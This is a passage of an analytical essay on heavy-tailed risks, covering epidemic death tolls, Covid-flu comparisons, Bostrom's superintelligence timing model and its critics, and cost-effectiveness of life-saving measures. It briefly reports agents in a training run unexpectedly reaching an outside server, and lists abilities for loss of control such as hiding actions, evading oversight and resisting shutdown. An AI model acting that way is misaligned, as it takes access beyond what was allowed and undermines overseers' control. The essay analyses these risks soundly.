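Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, measured how heavy the tail of epidemic death tolls is. They used 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid, which had killed about 133,500 when they wrote. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. In their data, the Black Death accounts for 39% of all deaths and the four deadliest epidemics for 82%. Without the Black Death, the average would be 3.0 million.

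They then fitted a power law to the epidemics that had killed more than about 200,000 people and estimated α at about 0.62. Taken literally, that implies an infinite average, which is impossible because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. After capping the toll at 7.7 billion deaths, they estimated the true average at about 7 million. Many historical tolls are little better than guesses, so they repeated the analysis 10,000 times, randomly changing each toll by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times, leaving out up to seven epidemics. The tail remained about as heavy. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that nobody should compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders, and that doing so leads people to dismiss reasonable caution as paranoia.

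The shape of the tail is less certain than the paper suggests. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, could fit the same data as well as a power law, and that it fitted significantly better when he included the smaller epidemics. This undermines the claim about an infinite average but not the warning about relying on past averages. With Corral's estimates, the average of the underlying log-normal distribution is about 600 times its median, so a typical epidemic is still a poor guide to the expected toll.

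The data also mix periods with very different medicine. The Black Death came centuries before antibiotics, and a similar outbreak of plague would probably kill far fewer people today. Marani and colleagues fitted their distribution only to epidemics before 1945, partly to exclude those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They also found a heavy tail, with an α of 0.71, but it describes epidemics that medicine can do little to stop, as may be the case in the first months of a new disease.

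### Covid and the flu

On March 9, 2020, President Trump tweeted that 37,000 Americans had died of flu the year before and that "life & the economy go on". He contrasted this with 546 confirmed coronavirus cases and 22 deaths. *Trump's Deceptive Comparison of the Coronavirus to the Flu* (FactCheck.org, 2020) lists the tweet with many similar remarks. By March 9, 2021, the coronavirus had killed 525,921 Americans, according to the Johns Hopkins University figures in Patient Care Online's *COVID-19 Updates* (2021). That was about 24,000 times the 22 deaths in the tweet and 14 times the flu deaths Trump had cited, despite the closures and distancing that followed.

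The tweet compared a full year of flu with the first ten days of reported Covid deaths. According to CIDRAP's *US COVID-19 death toll hits 500,000 as hospital cases drop*, the first reported American death came on February 29 and the toll reached 100,000 by May 28. The total therefore rose from 22 to 100,000 in 80 days, doubling in less than a week on average. The two figures also measured different things. Scientific American's *Comparing COVID-19 Deaths to Flu Deaths Is like Comparing Apples to Oranges* explains that such comparisons rest on a misunderstanding of how flu deaths are counted. The yearly flu toll is an estimate that allows for undiagnosed deaths, while the 22 Covid deaths were individual reported cases. The emergency doctor who wrote the article could remember only one flu death in more than seven years of practice.

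Judging the comparison only by what happened next would be unfair, because most outbreaks stay small. SARS killed fewer than a thousand people, and someone who played it down in 2003 by citing the flu would have seemed sensible afterwards. But by March 2020 there was already good evidence that the new virus was different. NPR (2020) reported that hospitals understood and planned for seasonal flu, whereas the new disease was hard to predict and had caused surges of intensive-care patients in China and Italy. Trump himself had told the journalist Bob Woodward on February 7 that the virus might be five times as lethal as flu.

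On March 24 he added car accidents to the comparison, saying that the country did not tell car companies to stop making cars. Road deaths were an even worse guide than flu, by a wide margin, because crashes aren't contagious. KFF Health News' *One Year In* says that infections don't drive most of the other leading causes of death either, so it is hard to imagine any of those rising as suddenly as Covid did.

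### When tail arguments prove too much

As early as January 26, 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb called for travel restrictions in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, because the new coronavirus was highly contagious, had already reached many countries, and could spread faster than past epidemics due to increased travel. They also argued more generally that societies must never take risks of ruin and should not apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to them, because repeated exposure eventually makes ruin certain.

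The rule is much harder to defend than the warning, because the size of the risk and whether it is falling still matter. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which tends towards zero as *n* grows. But the chance of survival takes about 700 exposures to fall to one half if *p* is 1 in 1,000, and about 700 million if *p* is 1 in a billion. If the risk starts at 1% and precautions halve it each time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%.

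Critics object that reasoning about rare, extreme outcomes can justify any precaution. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their AI systems are safe, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite even when its chance is negligible. Multiplying any probability above zero by infinity gives infinity, so the calculation can't distinguish a serious danger from a fanciful one. It can also justify opposite policies, since AI might cause a catastrophe or prevent one. The paper proposes rigorous risk assessment for each case instead.

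An estimate of a rare catastrophe's probability can look precise without describing how the catastrophe could happen. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a calculation that it labels naive. It extends a power law from past terrorist attacks, with an α of 0.5, to an attack that kills five billion people, and gets a probability of 0.000014 per attack. The calculation doesn't describe a germ that could kill that many people or how anyone would make it.

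Someone who wants an expensive precaution should therefore be able to explain how a small event could grow into a disaster, give evidence for the main steps, and give some reason to think the precaution would interrupt the process without causing greater harm. For a virus, this means evidence that each case leads to more than one other and that too few people are immune to stop the spread. Norman and colleagues could point to contagion and international spread, though they had less evidence about how well their remedy would work. A claim that a new kind of ladder might kill millions would fail this test because one person's fall doesn't cause others to fall.

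A demand for a mechanism can also be too strict. Stelling and colleagues quote an AI company's safety framework under which the company considers a catastrophic risk only if it can identify a causal pathway and simulate a threat along it. They criticize the framework's unexplained omission of loss of control and other risks. People may not understand every step of an unfamiliar danger in advance. An incomplete mechanism can still justify research and modest precautions, though it gives less support to a burdensome ban.

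### "AI has killed few people so far"

This statement covers harms with very different records. The injury record of robotaxis is useful because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and one crash rarely causes another. However, a software update could change the whole fleet's behaviour overnight. Suicides among chatbot users are common enough to count, but it is hard to tell which ones a chatbot caused.

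The records for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are much thinner. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust statistics. The lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they are, at least under the conditions of those years. Loss of control has no pre-AI baseline.

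The commentator Richard Hanania makes a more careful argument from the record in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026). He writes that the dangers of new technologies usually appear quickly, and that people died as soon as cars, trains and planes came into use. This is good evidence about dangers that arise in ordinary use, and some evidence about larger ones. Under a power law with an α of 0.5, there would be about 1,000 fatal events for every one that killed a million people, so a long absence of small disasters would make a huge one less likely.

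But that inference works only if small and large disasters come from the same process. An AI system may be unable to escape human control until it has several abilities at once. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. If no system has yet been capable of causing a loss of control, optimists and pessimists would both expect none to have happened, so its absence can't settle their disagreement.

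The same problem limits *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which argues that no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment appeared from 2023 to 2025. Those years are weak evidence about more capable systems. They would be stronger evidence if AI developed as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, with effects that unfold over decades while people and organizations remain in control. Regulators would then have time to learn from small accidents, as they did with cars.

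### What can stand in for a record

Near misses are one substitute, but people disagree about how to interpret them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents in a training session had unexpectedly accessed Hugging Face, an online repository of machine-learning tools. Many commentators saw this as proof of the dangers they had warned about. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, replies that the agents were not properly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server, which he doesn't consider hacking. Hanania compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. These are good reasons not to treat the incident as typical of a finished product, but the agents still reached a server that OpenAI had not expected them to. How alarming that is depends on how many other barriers stood between the agents and serious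 harm.

Tests of an AI model's abilities can help estimate such barriers. Murray and colleagues divide the risk of an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate these quantities without AI, then ask experts how each would change if a model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. If an attack has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack succeeds 11.8% of the time, a more than sevenfold increase that we could not predict from last year's count of successful attacks.

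The method still depends heavily on expert judgement. As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and they recommend modelling those separately.

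Tests can also miss rare behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that catastrophic behaviour may appear only in a few unusual situations, which are hard to sample. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. If 800 million users each had one conversation a week, the chatbot would give about 800 such answers a week.

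Where even these tests are of little help, researchers can build a causal model of the catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models loss of control with a hazard rate, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already. If the monthly rates add up to *H*, the total probability is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A constant rate of 1% a month gives an *H* of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%. In the model, more capable systems raise the hazard and safety research lowers it. The paper takes its 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff from another group's worked example, and it says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The model can therefore show what follows from its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

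For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.01% a month and doubles every six months. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1% in the first two years and 13% in the next two. Someone who expects safety research to lower the risk faster than new abilities raise it needs evidence about that research, because two years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely whether the risk was rising or falling.

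## Background deaths as a reason to accept AI risk

People can also cite background deaths as a reason to accept AI risk, because AI might prevent them. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, could cure most diseases and stop ageing. Every year without one would then mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, and anyone deciding whether to build it would have to weigh those deaths against the chance that it would kill everyone.

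The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, examines this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will probably kill them within months if they refuse surgery. Similarly, he argues, 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

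Bostrom claims that AI would have a very large effect on those 170,000 deaths, so they are part of the decision. If AI had no effect on them, citing them would be a change of subject. He considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

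### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

If a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year, their remaining life expectancy is 1/*m* years. Bostrom takes the average person's remaining life expectancy to be 40 years, so the death rate without superintelligence, *m*₀, is 1/40, or 25,000 micromorts a year. He supposes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate, *m*₁, is about 700 micromorts a year, or 1/1,400, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

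Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, and *x* the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Without superintelligence, the average person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. With an immediate launch they can expect (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. The launch is better for them if

(1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, which means *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

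If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The limit is this high because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people equals 82 million expected deaths. Ordinary causes kill 170,000 people a day, so they take about sixteen months to kill that many. If a superintelligence would end all these ordinary deaths on the day of its launch, then delaying the launch by sixteen months to remove one percentage point of extinction risk would leave the number of expected deaths roughly the same.

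That equation is incomplete. Ordinary deaths fall mostly on old people, while extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. (This difference nearly disappears if the old could also have lived another 1,400 years.) People who die of ordinary causes leave others behind to raise their children and carry on their work, but extinction would leave nobody. The 82 million is also an average over a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 8.2 billion, as is typical of heavy-tailed risks. And the sixteen months of ordinary deaths are a reason to accept the risk only if the AI system would prevent them, which a system that writes advertising copy would not.

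### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method. Bostrom therefore adds a second model in which safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower it by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and launching immediately would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of being saved by about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

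In general, if the risk *x* falls at a continuous rate λ, the best moment to launch comes when

λ*x* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *x*)

The first term is the gain from a safer launch. The second is the year of ordinary life people have while they wait, as a fraction of the 1,400 years they hope for. The right side is the loss from people who die before the launch. Solving for *x* gives (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ). The next table applies this formula, and the table's delays match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

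| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early makes sense when safety work progresses slowly, because waiting achieves little. When progress is very fast, a short delay is best because the work is soon done. The longest delays make sense when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

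In a more detailed version, Bostrom favours a pause late in development because researchers can test a system capable of superintelligence directly once it exists. He expects safety to improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% over the following year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The first two stages cut the risk almost in half. Waiting another year after that reduces it only slightly, so the best pause is about 1.3 years whether the risk started at 20% or 50%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, a decision-maker who could also speed up the stage before such a system exists should do so.

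But the model overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 205 million deaths a year, whereas the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come near the end of that period, and a constant rate moves many of them to the present. With the real rate, a year's delay in the first example would lose about 0.6 percentage points and still gain two. The formula then gives a launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%, after about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged during the wait, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter, but still much closer to a decade than to a year.

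### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. With a discount rate of 3%, a life with death rate *m* is worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year would wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

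If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that even an infinitely good outcome doesn't justify launching immediately when the risk is high and falling, because the same outcome will be available later at better odds. With a 3% discount rate and risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is better if the current risk is above about 34%, however good the outcome would be.

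Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. To allow for this, Bostrom also tries models in which each extra year matters less the more years a person already has. In one such model, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, a person facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait 8.4 years. The launch would then still have about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

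Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait long and people with miserable lives have less to lose. On an opposing view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would shift priority to the young and favour a longer delay. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

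The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom's summary, a planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If a third car adds little to someone's life, it isn't worth much risk of death. When Jones allowed AI to reduce mortality as well, the total risk worth accepting rose greatly, because people would be risking their lives for longer lives, which they don't want any less as they get richer. This helps to explain why Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are so high. People in his model could gain centuries of life, and greater wealth alone would justify far less risk.

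### Would people get the 1,400 years?

Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But a launch that kills nobody might still fail to stop ageing. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. People could then expect 176 years on average if they survived the launch, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 77%, because even a tenth of 1,400 years is much more than 40. If people also discount the future at 3%, however, the limit drops to about 7%. Neither assumption is extreme, but together they would lead someone who thinks the risk is 20% to reject the launch instead of accepting it.

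An average also doesn't show who benefits. If a tenth of the world's people got the treatment and the rest did not, the average would again be 176 years, but nine people in ten would face extinction for no gain in lifespan. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised this problem on the forum LessWrong. In the model, death is the worst possible outcome, but one of these readers added that some failures could be worse, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude.

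Means other than superintelligence could also reduce deaths, so Bostrom considers a version where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. In the same scenario as before, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

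Critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although such progress could greatly change his conclusion. The complaint is fair, because the tables that favour an immediate launch assume that medicine without superintelligence will achieve little more than it does now. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late. That would also be a reason to use such AI for research on ageing first and see how much it achieves. In the paper, he doubts that this would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world.

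### People who do not exist yet

Considering only people now alive drew the strongest criticism. One LessWrong commenter compared this perspective to that of someone willing to kill anybody who stood between them and a longer life. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on any faint hope of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

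Bostrom replied that he does not think this perspective is the whole truth. He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some influence, and wants to know what it implies. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic accepted that people care less about future generations but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right, and the difference matters because the model gives future people no weight.

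Giving future people full weight creates the opposite problem, because the interests of people now alive would hardly count. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, a figure the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) quotes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A 1% chance of preventing all those lives would outweigh more than a million years of background deaths. Häggström considers this an impractical detour, since an AI system that threatened future generations would also threaten everyone reading his paper.

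Moderate concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. A LessWrong commenter recalculated his timing model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. This seems a small sacrifice for cutting the chance of extinction by two-thirds.

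### Whose operation is it?

A heart patient decides whether to have surgery and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of everyone. Häggström instead compares the launch to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car. The possible gain and loss are both far smaller than with superintelligence, but the driver at least asks the passengers first.

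In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 response to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He proposes that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. A majority vote would still expose the minority to a risk it had rejected. But as Häggström acknowledges in his 2025 paper, giving every person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people. Theories of imposed risk face the same problem with ordinary traffic, which would be banned if everyone it puts at risk had a veto.

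Jan Kulveit similarly objected on LessWrong that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and hands the decision to a social planner. Bostrom answered that even a patient who has the final say may want an analysis of the options, and that he was offering one without deciding who should choose. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle an AI company to act on the result.

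People would also have good reason to vote differently. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in terms of length of life they lose almost nothing by waiting another year while the risk falls. But if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the formula gives someone with a 5% chance of dying this year a reason to launch once the risk is down to 32%. The model maximizes the life expectancy of an average person, who is in neither position.

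### A chance for everyone or certain death for most

In a note, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A LessWrong commenter objected that the simple model therefore treats two very different launches alike. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, even though almost everyone would call the second monstrous. The first would probably leave nobody, while the second would leave about 246 million people who could have children and rebuild.

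Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish between deliberately killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. He also noted that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but produces very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in themselves.

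The first reply is correct, but the timing model has the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the model's best time to launch is when the risk reaches 32%. Under the model, a launch certain to kill 32% of people, more than 2.6 billion, would be equally acceptable. The second reply has some force, because a developer, unlike a murderer, hopes that nobody will die. But a developer who launches while expecting a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. It would also be odd to prefer a plan on grounds of equality because its failure would kill everyone.

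The objection works because the model adds up expected years of life, and each person's expected years are the same in both cases if a lottery picks the survivors. The objection is compatible with the view that background deaths should count, since a person can accept that view and still give extra weight to avoiding an outcome with no survivors.

### What Australians would accept

Bostrom's models calculate what would be in people's interests, which may differ from what they want. Some people have tried to state how much risk they would personally accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his limit the "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, because after 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct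 than alive.

A 2025 survey asked 933 Australians about similar choices. According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

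If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the ten-year delay would prevent about 370 million expected deaths. Around 620 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time. Judged by expected deaths alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if an earlier launch would have prevented fewer than about six in ten of those ordinary deaths. Many people probably doubt that AI would prevent anywhere near that many. The other answer is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's approach, because twenty more years would justify a risk of up to 33% in his simple model, but half the participants refused a risk of 1%.

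In his response to Bostrom, Häggström writes that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. The survey partly supports him, but half the participants did not rule out such a risk. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, because they may have different beliefs about AI, care about their grandchildren, or misjudge what is good for them. Some participants may also have reacted to the word "catastrophe" without giving much weight to the probability. But caring about one's grandchildren is not a mistake, so the answers are evidence that the model leaves out things people value.

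The question about a ten-year delay also assumed that the delay would work. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could fail. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer using its head start for extra safety work, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. A LessWrong commenter replied that several of the problems on his list describe a pause that fails to happen, so they don't count against one that succeeds. Supporters of a pause still have to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

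### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the same survey, 94% of participants expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that, based on expert forecasts, it is at least 4,000 times riskier, or 30,000 times according to AI experts, and compares this to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. These multiples depend on forecasts separate from the survey, whose technical report is dated November 26, 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

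The calculation starts from about 150 deaths a year on commercial flights. Four thousand times that is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five aircraft with roughly 330 people each. Noetel gives forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million expected deaths. A 2% chance of catastrophe produces that total if the average catastrophe kills about 2.3 billion people. For the AI experts, a 12% chance and a multiple of 30,000 give an average of 2.8 billion.

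Those averages make sense if "catastrophe" includes events that kill about a tenth of humanity as well as extinction. Suppose a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, and forecasters give it a 2% probability and extinction a separate probability of about 0.4%. The expected deaths are then 2% of 800 million plus 0.4% of 8 billion, or 48 million, which is about 4,300 times the toll from flying. The AI experts' probabilities, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, give almost exactly 30,000 times that toll. Both results match the published multiples, so the arithmetic is probably sound, though Noetel may not have used this exact method.

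The result compares the world's total expected deaths from AI with its total deaths from flying, so it is a poor guide to the danger of a flight to a person on board. An expected 600,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people is 75 micromorts per person. One flight, at Noetel's figure of one death per 30 million, is about 0.03 micromorts, so a year of AI risk would equal about 2,250 flights. That yearly risk would also be less than the 108 micromorts that the average American faced on the roads in 2025, and about 1% of the world's background mortality. Depending on the baseline, the same forecast can make AI look either thousands of times too dangerous or safer than driving.

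The comparison with aircraft also treats an uncertain forecast as if it were a steady series of crashes. Investigators count the 150 deaths each year, whereas the 600,000 figure is an average derived from a small chance of an enormous disaster, which may be much more likely in some decades than in others. For AI to match aviation's yearly toll, its chance of causing extinction by 2100 would have to be about 1.4 in a million, even if it caused no smaller disasters. Under Bostrom's simple model, a chance as high as 97% could be acceptable. These limits differ so much partly because the aviation standard ignores lives that AI might save, while the simple model assumes that AI would save almost everyone.

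## From the size of a problem to its priority

Even if AI is thousands of times more dangerous than flying, a government would still not know how to divide its next million dollars between AI safety and air safety. That decision depends on how much harm the money would prevent in each area, rather than on how much harm each problem does in total. Heart disease kills more people than anything else, yet the next million might save more lives if spent on something rarer.

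### The next dollar

The cost-effectiveness of a measure is its cost divided by the good it does, for example in dollars per death prevented or per year of life saved. Decisions about extra money should use the marginal figure, which is based on what the next dollar would achieve rather than what the average dollar has achieved so far. A vaccination programme may have saved lives cheaply in the cities, but if it has already reached every child there, the next dollar has to pay for trips to remote villages.

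Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, often split the marginal figure into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

The three factors are called scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is greater when a problem gets little money, because a dollar is then a bigger share of the total spent on it. In this invented example, the two problems are equally tractable.

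| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Present spending a year | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of 1% more spending | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Fall in deaths from 1% more spending | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Deaths prevented | 50 | 1 |
| Cost per death prevented | $2 million | $100,000 |

Problem A kills 50 times as many people as Problem B, but it already gets 1,000 times as much money, so preventing a death there costs 20 times as much. Problem B's advantage would shrink as its budget grew. If each 1% increase in its spending prevented one more death, preventing a death would cost the same for both problems once B's budget reached $200 million. A neglected problem also isn't always cheap to reduce, since people may be ignoring it because nobody knows how to solve it.

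Real differences can be larger than this. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness, estimates that handing out malaria nets prevents the death of a child under five for about $7,000. Malaria kills far fewer people than heart disease, but few heart treatments in rich countries could save a life at that price.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

When one budget pays for two things, "what about the other one?" is a sound question, and the answer can matter a lot. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The overall median was $42,000 per year of life saved, but medians differed widely between categories. The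 last column of the table shows how many years of life $10 million would save at each median.

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year | Life-years for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 | 526 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 | 208 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 | 3.6 |

In a second study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham asked what the country could gain by moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones. According to Tengs's summary for NCPA, a think tank, 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, and the same money could have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

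The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who opposed Graham's appointment to lead the White House office that reviews regulations, found that much of the money the study "moved" to better uses was never being spent. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 measures as wholly unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted spending on at least 59 rules that the EPA never had in force. Tengs replied that companies might have taken some of these steps voluntarily, but that seems unlikely for steps that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved and earned the companies nothing.

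Heinzerling also objects that the studies left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, and that they discounted future years of life by 5% a year, which shrinks the benefit of preventing cancers that appear decades after exposure. Some measures appeared more than once with very different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants cost $2.3 million per life-year in one entry and $51 million in another.

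The figure of 60,200 lives is therefore unreliable, and it was never good evidence that regulation kills people, because less than 2% of the possible gain came from reallocating money within the EPA. The wide range of costs is harder to dismiss, even if many entries are rough, because the 150-fold gap between medicine and toxin control would still be large after correcting for considerable error. But regulators had already rejected many of the least cost-effective measures. Nine of the ten most expensive measures on the list were toxin controls, and no agency had implemented any of the nine.

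A budget should also reflect more than cost per life-year. DCP3, a project that compares ways of controlling disease around the world, treats it as "only one consideration" in dividing up resources. A health ministry might reasonably pay somewhat more per life-year to reach people it has always neglected, but it would need a much better reason to pay 150 times more.

### Robotaxis or roundabouts?

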